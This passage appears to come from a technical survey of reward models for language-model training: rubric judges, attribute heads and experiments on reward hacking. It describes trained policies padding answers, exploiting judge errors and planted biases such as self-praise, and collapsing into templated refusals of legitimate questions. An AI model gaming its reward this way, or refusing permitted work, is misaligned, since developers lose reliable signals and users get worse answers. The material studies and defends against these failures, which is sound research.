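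Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how small a judge can be if it has criterion labels to learn from, in this case supplied by GPT-4o. They tried three ways of getting a verdict from a frozen Qwen3-1.7B on science questions. Having the model write yes or no gave a macro-F1 of 0.443, comparing its probabilities for the two words gave 0.449, and training a linear head on its internal features gave 0.835. With only 100 training questions, the linear head still reached 0.805.

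This linear head is built like an attribute head, but its input includes the criterion. It transfers to new subjects, though it scores somewhat lower on them. On medical criteria, a head trained on science labels scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical labels.

Using the 1.7B judge as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts. Larger linear-head judges produced worse policies, which scored 0.588 with the 4B judge and 0.506 with the 8B judge, although these judges were slightly more accurate on fixed responses. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger judges gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the policy may have learned some of GPT-4o's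 quirks. As a partial check, members of the research team compared answers blind and preferred the trained policy to the original in 72 of 100 comparisons.

### Whether rubric labels contain the comparison

A developer can turn rubric labels into a comparison by comparing two responses' totals, as Xie and colleagues point out, so the labels, like ratings, can seem strictly richer than comparisons. But the rubric and its weights determine the result, and a person who reads both responses may disagree with it.

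In the blue-sky example, the totals favour A by 0.67 to 0.50, but a parent might still prefer B for a charming analogy that no criterion mentions. The yes/no format also doesn't record how far a response misses a criterion, since 81 words and 800 words both break the limit. Fitting the weights to comparisons wouldn't solve either problem, and it would require comparisons anyway.

Rubric-ARROW's results give a rough idea of how often rubric totals and preferences differ. Plain totals tied in 29% of pairs on InfoBench and 26% on IFBench, so they didn't rank those pairs. On HelpSteer3, its probability-based totals agreed with the recorded preference 70.2% of the time. The disagreements include the judge's mistakes, poor rubrics and noise in the preferences, as well as real conflicts.

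Agreement is much higher when one response is clearly better. In the blind check of the small judge's policy, people preferred the response with the higher GPT-4o rubric total in 69 of 72 pairs without ties. Each pair compared a response from a trained policy with one from an untrained policy. Rubric totals are probably a good substitute for comparisons when responses differ widely in quality, but a poor one for the close pairs where comparisons are most useful.

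This problem is easy to miss when the rubric also defines the right answer. Xie and colleagues report that their 1.7B judge ranks 92.4% of pairs correctly on one of their datasets, where the correct order is set by GPT-4o's rubric totals. The figure shows that the judge reproduces the rubric, and it would be the same even if people disagreed with every ranking.

### What a rubric can inherit from preferences

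A rubric writer trained only to predict preferences learns whatever predicts them, including labellers' bad habits. Suppose labellers choose the longer response in 65% of pairs. A rubric that asks only for "thorough detail" could then be right 65% of the time. Suppose also that one response is more accurate in just 20% of pairs, and labellers prefer it in 90% of those. A rubric that asks only for accuracy, with the judge guessing whenever both responses are equally accurate, would be right in

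0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

of pairs. Training would favour the rubric about detail. The bias would then have a respectable name, and a policy that learned to pad its answers would appear to be meeting a standard.

By contrast, training can lead the rubric writer to omit criteria for rare faults. A criterion about dangerous advice earns no reward when both responses are safe, and the penalty on long rubrics discourages including it. Developers should add such criteria by hand, as with VisionReward's safety questions.

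Filtering rubrics by agreement with the preference labels doesn't correct labelling mistakes, because it treats every label as correct. If a labeller picked the wrong answer by mistake, CDRRM keeps a rubric that favours that answer and discards one that favours the right answer. C2 would mark the better rubric as misleading and train its judge to reject it. Jian and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the quality of the preference data "still fundamentally bounds performance".

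On the other hand, rubric judges have so far been less swayed by style than Bradley–Terry models trained on similar data. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is better presented, PaTaRM scored 74.7 and its Bradley–Terry counterpart 56.2. Qwen3-8B scored 62.8 before preference training, so the training made the Bradley–Terry model worse on these pairs and the rubric judge better. NVIDIA's yes/no model also beat its Bradley–Terry counterpart, 80.5 to 64.2, but it learned from written comments rather than preferences. Stating a criterion seems to direct the judge towards substance when there is a definite error to find. These results are weaker evidence for open-ended writing, where "thorough detail" might be a virtue or just padding.

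To test whether a rubric-writing model learns labellers' preference for longer responses, researchers could train one model on ordinary comparisons and another on a subset in which longer responses win exactly half the time. If the first model's rubrics reward detail, examples or completeness much more often, it has learned that preference.

### Cost, flexibility and auditing

| | Attribute heads | Rubric judge with a yes/no score | Rubric judge that writes its reasoning |
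|---|---|---|---|
| Work per response | One pass for all attributes | One pass per criterion | Often thousands of generated tokens |
| Adding a criterion | New labels and a new head | A new sentence | A new sentence |
| What a person can check | A score under a fixed name | A verdict on a stated criterion | A verdict and the reason given for it |

The computation a judge needs depends more on how it answers than on whether it uses a rubric. NVIDIA's yes/no model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task, while its version that reasons first takes more than 10. The science rubrics in the small-judge study had 7.5 criteria on average, so marking one response with the 1.7B judge takes about as much computation as one pass through a 13B model. That judge used 2.3 hours of computing during training, compared with 25 hours for the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts. The whole run was only 1.26 times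 faster with the 1.7B judge, because generating responses and updating the policy took most of the time. Labels for the linear head cost about $2.43.

Adding a sentence to a rubric is much easier than adding a head to a reward model, but the judge may not apply the new criterion well. Before relying on the judge for that criterion, a developer should compare its verdicts with human labels on perhaps a hundred responses.

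How the criteria are combined into a total also affects how easily someone can audit it. With a weighted average, anyone can remove a criterion and recompute the result. For example, removing the word limit raises A's total to 1.0 and lowers B's to 0.25. Rubric-ARM and PaTaRM combine the criteria inside the language model, so finding out what a criterion contributed requires running the judge again without it. Many criteria may contribute very little. When Liu and colleagues deleted criteria at random from existing rubrics and retrained a reward model, its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%.

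Attribute heads are easier to audit than per-prompt rubrics in one respect, because there are only a few definitions to read. If a rubric writer produces seven criteria for each of 100,000 prompts, nobody will read all 700,000. A reviewer can instead sample them, or search for words such as "detailed" and "engaging" and check how often the criteria containing them determine which response wins.

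## Testing whether the extra labels reduce reward hacking

A fair test of absolute labels would train two reward models on the same responses, give only one of them the extra labels, and optimize a policy hard against each. An independent gold judge would then score the policies' answers. If one reward model sees more responses than the other, the extra text could explain its advantage. If the optimization is weak, neither model's errors will affect the policies much. A gold judge with the same training data or base model as the reward models may make the same mistakes they do. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions, though one SMORM experiment comes close.

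### SMORM's optimization experiments

In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models built on Gemma 2B, using 80,000 comparisons from Skywork. For SMORM, their joint training method, they added HelpSteer2's ratings only for responses already in the comparisons, so the joint model got new labels but no new text.

They optimized a Gemma 2B policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, with no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. In a separate test, they used best-of-n sampling on 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 405. The gold judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They compared SMORM with four alternatives:

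- a plain classifier, trained only on the comparisons
- GRM, which also trains the backbone to generate text
- ODIN, which tries to separate quality from length
- a comparison model and an attribute model, trained separately and then averaged

The paper's curves show that under PPO, the gold score rose for SMORM, GRM and the averaged models but fell for ODIN. Under best-of-n sampling, it fell for GRM as the KL divergence grew and rose modestly for ODIN. The averaged models beat GRM and ODIN but did worse than the plain classifier. SMORM did best in both tests.

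This is the best evidence so far that the ratings themselves can reduce hacking. SMORM worked about equally well whether the reward was the preference head alone or an average of all the heads. With the preference head alone, the policy had only one score to raise, so the result doesn't support the idea that hacking is harder because a policy has to raise several attribute scores at once. If the ratings helped, it must have been by changing the features that the preference head uses.

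The poor result for the averaged models is easy to explain. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, with variance v_p for the preference model and v_a for the attribute model. The error in their average has variance

(v_p + v_a)/4,

which is smaller than v_p only if v_a is less than 3v_p. If the attribute model's error variance is five times as large, averaging raises the variance to 1.5v_p. Weights of 5/6 and 1/6 would lower it to 0.83v_p, so even a weak attribute model can help if it gets a small enough weight.

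#### Runs that also added responses

Zhang and colleagues' other experiments isolate the effect of the labels less clearly. In one, they trained the reward models on 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback but also gave SMORM the HelpSteer2 ratings. SMORM therefore had up to 20,000 rated responses in addition to the 40,000 responses in the comparisons. Under PPO, the gold score rose and then fell for the plain classifier and GRM, but kept rising for SMORM. Under best-of-n sampling with Gemma reward models, the gold score fell for the plain classifier, levelled off for GRM and rose for SMORM.

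When the reward model was the larger Mistral 7B, trained on Skywork's comparisons, neither the plain classifier nor GRM showed clear reward hacking. SMORM still reached a higher gold score, so its advantage in this setting was a better policy rather than the prevention of a collapse.

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. SMORM's reward here was the preference head alone.

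| Comparisons and ratings used for SMORM | Opponent | SMORM wins | Ties | SMORM loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | Plain classifier | 75.7% | 0.5% | 23.8% |
| 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | GRM | 69.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| 400,000 and UltraFeedback | Plain classifier | 71.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| 400,000 and UltraFeedback | GRM | 65.7% | 0.7% | 33.6% |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so these wins are too large to be due to chance. The extra responses might explain them, though. GPT-4o was also told to consider each answer's "level of detail", which could favour a policy that had learned to write more.

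#### How far to trust the gold judge

The 7B gold judge may be too weak to detect some kinds of hacking. It is probably similar to Zhang and colleagues' own plain Mistral classifier, which was trained on 400,000 comparisons from the same collection and scored 52.4% on RewardBench's hard chat section, barely better than guessing. If the gold judge has the same weakness, it can't reliably distinguish a good answer from a polished bad one.

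The gold judge was also trained on different preferences from the models trained on Skywork's comparisons, so part of any fall in the gold score could reflect that difference rather than reward hacking. In the runs with Mistral reward models, the proxy and the gold judge shared a base model, so they may have made some of the same errors.

A rising curve also doesn't rule out a later fall in the gold score. Under the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, a score still rising at a KL divergence of 5 could be falling by 8. A 2B policy may also find fewer ways to exploit the reward model than a larger one would.

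Zhang and colleagues scored the policies' answers with SMORM's attribute heads to see what the policies had learned. Training against the plain classifier raised the scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which is plausibly reward hacking. Training against SMORM raised all five scores, but this result is less informative because the attribute heads share a backbone with the preference head, whose score the policy was trained to maximize.

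Benchmark results for reward models give little sign that ratings alone protect against style bias. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the more detailed one, seven open models classed as single-score by Zhang and colleagues got between 44.0% and 53.0%, about the same as guessing. The attribute-based ArmoRM got 50.1%. Nemotron-4-340B, also trained on attributes, did best at 56.1%, but it is many times larger than the others.

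### Whether another regularizer would work as well

Learning to predict the ratings as a second task regularizes the model by restricting how the backbone's features can change, so the ratings might reduce hacking even if their content hardly matters. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes overoptimization to too much variation in hidden-state norms, which are the lengths of the feature vectors.

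The Bradley–Terry loss can encourage long feature vectors. Doubling the features of both responses doubles the gap between their scores. If the gap grows from 3 to 6, the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.002, even though the order of the responses hasn't changed. A rating loss counteracts this. If an attribute head correctly predicts a 3, doubling the features makes it predict a 6 and raises the squared error from 0 to 9. Directly penalizing the length of the feature vectors might have the same effect without any ratings.

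ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, offers a partial test of whether adding any extra task is enough to reduce reward hacking. It has two heads on a shared backbone. Training makes one head's score track response length and keeps the other's as unrelated to length as possible. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward. Length is easy to predict and a poor guide to quality, so the length head serves roughly as a placebo. ODIN's gold score fell under PPO in the test where SMORM's rose, which suggests that an extra task isn't enough by itself. But ODIN also removes length from the quality score, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra task.

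GRM is a more direct test of regularization, because its text-generation loss adds no labels beyond the comparisons. That loss still uses the comparisons, for example by training the model to write the chosen responses, so the test isn't pure. GRM did worse than SMORM throughout, but Zhang and colleagues may have tested a weak version. When they trained GRM themselves with four different weights on the extra loss, it always scored below the plain classifier on RewardBench. Yet in the results they took from the GRM paper, seven of eight versions trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the plain classifier.

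A better control would keep SMORM's architecture but replace the ratings with something learnable but irrelevant, such as the number of commas in each response. Randomly shuffled ratings would be a weaker control, because the head trained on them could minimize its error by predicting the average for every response. If the comma-trained model resisted hacking as well as SMORM, the content of the ratings would not explain SMORM's resistance.

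### Pragma-VL and the single-head collapse

In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much more dramatic failure. They trained reward models for a chatbot that answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and weighted the two scores for each question. A harmless question might get a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a dangerous one the reverse.

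Their preferred reward model has three heads, for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted total. Writing r_w for the weighted head's score, r for all three scores and s for their labels, the loss is

(1 − λ) × average of [−log σ(r_w(x, y_c) − r_w(x, y_r))] + λ × average of ‖r(x, y) − s‖².

This resembles SMORM's loss, except that the weighted head learns from comparisons and ratings at once. The training data had 7,853 pairs and 13,802 rated responses. Wen and colleagues made the pairs from the ratings, so the comparisons added no new judgements. They mostly paired responses whose weighted totals differed by more than 3.6 out of a possible 4.

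They compared this model with two others. One had a single head for the weighted total. The other had helpfulness and harmlessness heads, which they trained first and then froze, and a small network that combined the two scores. They used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. In the table, a win rate of 50% means the answers were as good as the original model's, according to GPT-4o.

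| Reward model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Single head | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Two heads, then a combiner | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| Three heads trained together | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% |

(The win rates are for the BeaverTails-V benchmark, and the attack rates are for MM-SafetyBench.)

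The policy trained against the single head gave templated refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions. GPT-4o had been instructed to rate an unexplained refusal −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, so its weighted total could never be above 0. A reward model that matched its labels would have preferred almost any good answer to these refusals, so the policy was exploiting an error in the reward model.

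However, this experiment doesn't test whether to add absolute labels, because the single-head model also learned from both comparisons and absolute scores. It lacked only the breakdown into helpfulness and harmlessness. The result is evidence for predicting those scores separately, and even that evidence has several problems:

- The single-head model was surprisingly inaccurate before any reinforcement learning. On validation pairs with the largest possible score difference, it was right 81.4% of the time, while the three-head model was right 98.7% of the time. An ordinary reward model should find such pairs easy, so poor training settings may be partly to blame.
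- The combiner had an almost impossible task. It saw only the two scores and not the question. A response with 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness should get a total of 2 on a harmless question and −2 on a dangerous one, but the combiner had to give both the same total.
- The three-head row comes from the complete Pragma-VL system, whose policy first went through extra training to recognize risky images. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the other policies did too.
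- GPT-4o produced the training labels and judged the final answers, so it wasn't an independent gold judge.

The extra training doesn't explain the collapse, because the three-head reward still gave win rates of 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness when Wen and colleagues left it out. But it does explain much of the complete system's advantage on another benchmark, SPA-VL. The system's harmlessness win rate there was 87.9%, compared with 53.0% without the extra training and 48.3% for the combiner.

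Wen and colleagues also trained on hacked answers, replacing some of the rejected responses with formulaic outputs that a single-head model had encouraged. According to the paper, all three designs used the same data, so the single-head model was trained on examples of such behaviour marked as bad and still rewarded it. Adding these examples may be an easy precaution for developers, however many heads the model has.

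### How policies exploit rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into more parts than two or five attribute heads do, but it doesn't stop reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes. A rubric judge can wrongly decide that a response meets a criterion, or it can correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The results were checked by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training.

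#### Errors by the judge

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

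The results with the weak judge are convincing because the errors increased as the policy learned. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase. On HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept nearly all of its gain.

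The 15–28% for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, might not be exploitation. On about 3,200 medical verdicts labelled by human experts, that judge had a macro-F1 of 80.2, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The science results were similar. The panel was no better than the training judge by this measure, so ordinary disagreement between them could account for much of the difference.

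Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 errors into three groups. In 36%, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as explaining two items when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response hadn't stated, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. A developer could avoid some of these errors by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

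They also found a way to monitor training without a panel. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became when the rubric was removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Changes in the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until about the end. The method shows when to stop training, but only if the rubric is worth following.

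#### What the rubric leaves out

With the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained medical policy's answers with the original model's. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

| Quality, rated 1–7 without the rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
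| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. We would expect this from the rubrics, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

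However, the comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral. Its instructions told the judges to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they penalized what the rubrics encouraged. Without a comparison by doctors or patients, we can't tell how much worse the longer answers really were.

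The conflict was smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating without rubrics fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller drop must come from the different questions. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on accuracy and avoiding faults, but they can't explain the difference because the policy never trained on them and these judges never saw them. Testing whether penalties help would require training one policy on the original rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more penalties, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

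#### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which errors a judge will make. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a bias by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, or a particular word or format. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on medical questions, with one bias at a time.

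The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In those runs, the biased reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the policy apparently never produced the rewarded feature often enough to learn it.

Policies learned a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, where 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. Policies took more than 450 steps to learn each of the two features with ratios below 0.6, but only 68 and 116 steps to learn the two with ratios above 1. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. It would make length especially risky because good answers are often longer than bad ones, so a policy can start to learn length while it is still improving.

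### Changing the rubric during training

A policy can learn a trick more easily if the same criterion rewards that trick at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their totals stay comparable. The judge marks the full rubric anyway, so the method needs no extra judging.

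On average, dropout with rate f only shrinks a response's advantage over the rest of its group by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's normalization cancels. What changes is the noise. If criterion k has weight w_k and the response beats the group's average on it by δ_k, the variance of the advantage is about

f(1 − f) × (w_1²δ_1² + w_2²δ_2² + …).

Suppose one response's advantage comes from a single criterion with weight 4, and another's comes from four criteria with weight 1 each. If every δ is 0.5, both have an advantage of 2 under the full rubric. When half the criteria are randomly dropped, both average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from being better on several criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

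The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the models on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. For the 8B model without dropout, the medical gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

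| Qwen3-8B | Peak gold score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both subjects, the policy trained without dropout was better at its peak than the policy trained with dropout was later in training. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, especially in science. But finding the peak requires a good independent measure during training. Yang and colleagues' gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so dropout is useful for a developer who can't afford to check often.

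The gains varied with model size and dropout rate, from nothing for the 1.7B medical model at the 50% rate to 7 points for the 8B science model. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear headings, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group together, which improved the gold score further at every model size. A method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses did worse than using the unchanged rubric, with an average medical gold score of 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

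Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so if no criterion penalizes padding, no random subset will either. The study's gold judge also marked answers against rubrics, though different ones from those used in training, so the study mainly measures judging errors. It would probably miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric from the comparison.

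### Keeping an overall comparison beside the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a good reason to compare whole answers as well as score them against a rubric. An overall comparison can penalize padding or misleading emphasis even if the rubric has no criterion for it. In 304 of the 432 medical prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, the rubric favoured the trained policy but the overall comparison favoured the original, a problem that a developer looking only at rubric scores would have missed.

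But comparisons can miss hacking too. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their finished policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers. The policy that had learned self-praise did worse than a policy trained without the planted bias on an instruction-following test (23.7 compared with 33.3), but better on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5). The self-praise may have swayed the judge, much as assertive rewrites swayed Tripathi and colleagues' judges.

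Adding a preference score to the reward helps only if it has enough weight. Suppose padding raises the rubric total by 0.3 and lowers the preference score by 0.2, with both on the same scale. If v is the weight on the preference score, padding changes the reward by

0.3(1 − v) − 0.2v = 0.3 − 0.5v.

With equal weights, the combined reward for padding is positive, at 0.05, so the policy learns to pad its answers. The preference model's weight has to exceed 0.6 to discourage this. If the preference model and the rubric both reward longer answers, no choice of weights will discourage padding.

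None of these rubric studies trained a policy on rubric scores and an independent overall preference together, so the benefit of combining them is untested. To test it, researchers could train three copies of a policy on the same prompts, rewarding one with the rubric total, one with a preference score and one with both. People who hadn't seen the rubrics would then compare the answers at several points during training, since reward hacking may appear only late. Experts would need to check the facts separately, because a reader who likes a confident answer may not notice that it's wrong.

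A developer can also use pairwise comparisons to check the rubric, which is cheaper than training on them. At each checkpoint, the developer can have people compare a few hundred of the new policy's answers with the original policy's, then read the cases where the rubric total rose but people preferred the old answer. If people keep giving the same reason, such as padding or an irrelevant disclaimer, the developer can add a criterion that penalizes it.

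## Testing whether attribute scores explain the reward

Suppose a reward model gives an answer a correctness score of 3.8 out of 4 and a high reward. We can conclude that the answer got a high reward for being correct only if the correctness head measures correctness, rather than length or a confident tone, and its score is part of the reward that the policy learns to maximize. Checking what the head measures requires experiments, but we can tell from the model's design whether its score is part of the reward.

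### Which designs keep the reward decomposable

| Design | The reward | How much of it the attribute scores make up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Weights × attribute scores | All |
| ArmoRM | The same, with weights chosen for each prompt | All, after the verbosity correction |
| SMORM-L | Mean of the attribute heads | All |
| SMORM-M | Preference score averaged with attribute scores | Part |
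| SMORM-F | Preference head | None |
| Ratings, then comparisons | One score | None |

When the reward is just a weighted sum of the attribute scores, multiplying each weight by the difference in scores shows why one response beat another. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for coherence, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Response A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and response B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Coherence has the largest weight and adds 0.45 to each reward, but it contributes nothing to A's lead of 0.07. Correctness adds 0.09 to the lead and helpfulness subtracts 0.02.

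With SMORM-F, the attribute heads describe the features that the preference head also uses, but they don't produce the reward. Write w for the preference head's weights, v_k for those of attribute head k and f for the features. Then

w = a_1 v_1 + … + a_K v_K + u,

where u is perpendicular to every attribute head. The preference score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores plus u · f, and no attribute score describes that last term. With five attribute heads and thousands of features, nothing in the design of Zhang and colleagues keeps it small. A developer can estimate its importance by predicting differences in preference score between responses to the same prompt from the differences in their attribute scores. If the attributes account for 60% of the variance, they leave 40% of the reward's variation unexplained.

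A reward model trained on ratings and then on comparisons outputs only a single score. In Wang and colleagues' best model, that score ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 instead of from 0 to 4.

Even an exact sum doesn't show what caused each score. Because each layer of a reward model adds something to the final features, *reward-lens* could split the reward exactly into contributions from 64 components, two for each of 32 layers. It compared these contributions with how much the reward changed when each component's activity on the preferred response was replaced with its activity on the rejected one. In one helpfulness test on a Skywork model, the last layer made the largest contribution (5.6 points), but replacing part of the first layer changed the reward most (30.3 points). The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each of the underlying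 correlations came from one pair of responses, so the exact values mean little.

The paper includes ArmoRM but never tests whether each of its heads measures the attribute it is named after. It replaces ArmoRM's prompt-dependent reward with the average direction of the 19 heads, which no policy optimizes. It also finds that ArmoRM relied on more varied components than Skywork across tests of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, but these categories are groups of RewardBench pairs, not ArmoRM heads.

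### Why a high benchmark score doesn't validate a head

Errors in two heads can cancel. Suppose the reward is 0.4 × helpfulness + 0.6 × correctness. For every extra 100 words, the helpfulness head adds 0.3 points that it shouldn't and the correctness head subtracts 0.2. The effect on the reward is

0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.

This model would have the same accuracy on a preference benchmark as a model with perfect heads. However, when one answer is 200 words longer than another, the longer answer's helpfulness score is 0.6 too high relative to the shorter answer's, and its correctness score is 0.4 too low.

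Researchers studying concept-based models call this kind of contamination leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as predicted concept values that encode something other than what people understand by the concept's name. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) distinguish leaked information about the final task from that about other concepts. Their leakage measures strongly predicted how a model behaved when someone changed a concept's value by hand. Attribute heads face both risks, since a correctness head may also encode general preference or another attribute.

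*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured concept accuracy separately from preference accuracy. GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better on each of ten concepts, and the team tested several ways of choosing which of these labels to collect. The best method improved concept accuracy faster than random selection did, but preference accuracy stayed about the same, so tracking it alone would have missed the improvement. The study measured agreement with GPT-4o, so it can't show that the concepts matched human judgement.

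Laguna and colleagues also criticize ArmoRM for repeating concepts, labelling them unevenly across datasets and not evaluating individual concepts. The repetition was deliberate, but the lack of evaluation is a real gap.

### Correlation between heads

Scores from two heads should correlate about as strongly as human ratings of the same two attributes. In HelpSteer2, human ratings of coherence and helpfulness correlate at 0.50. If a model's scores for the two correlate at 0.95 on the same responses, the coherence head has probably learned general quality. A correlation of 0.95 between correctness and helpfulness scores would be unremarkable, because the human ratings correlate at 0.94.

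The comparison needs an allowance for noise in the ratings. If the errors in two ratings are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratings correlate at only 0.44. Good heads predict something closer to the average rating, so their predictions could correlate at nearly 0.7 even if neither head is flawed. The measured correlation also depends on the method of analysis. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the same human graders had an excess correlation between traits of 0.00–0.26 under one statistical calibration and 0.36–0.59 under another.

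Sometimes the attribute labels are strongly correlated before any training. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on four qualities in one response. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human raters. Heads trained on such ratings would give nearly the same scores, even if each fitted its own labels well.

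The angle between two heads' weights is a poor substitute for the correlation between their scores. If one head uses only feature 1 and another uses only feature 2, their weights are perpendicular, but their scores will still correlate at 0.9 if the two features do across responses.

### Pairs and edits that isolate one attribute

A more direct test is to change one quality of a response and leave the rest alone. The table uses invented numbers to show how much three heads' scores change on average after each of three edits.

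| Edit | Correctness | Verbosity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong date | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Add a paragraph repeating the answer | +0.6 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Shuffle the sentences | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The verbosity and coherence heads behave as their names suggest. The correctness head responds to the corrected date, but padding moves it three times as much, so a policy could raise this score more easily by repeating itself than by checking facts. If score changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 across pairs, 200 pairs give a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to detect all the larger changes. Some edits should move several heads, since correcting a date also makes an answer more helpful. Human ratings of a sample of answers before and after editing would show how much each score should change.

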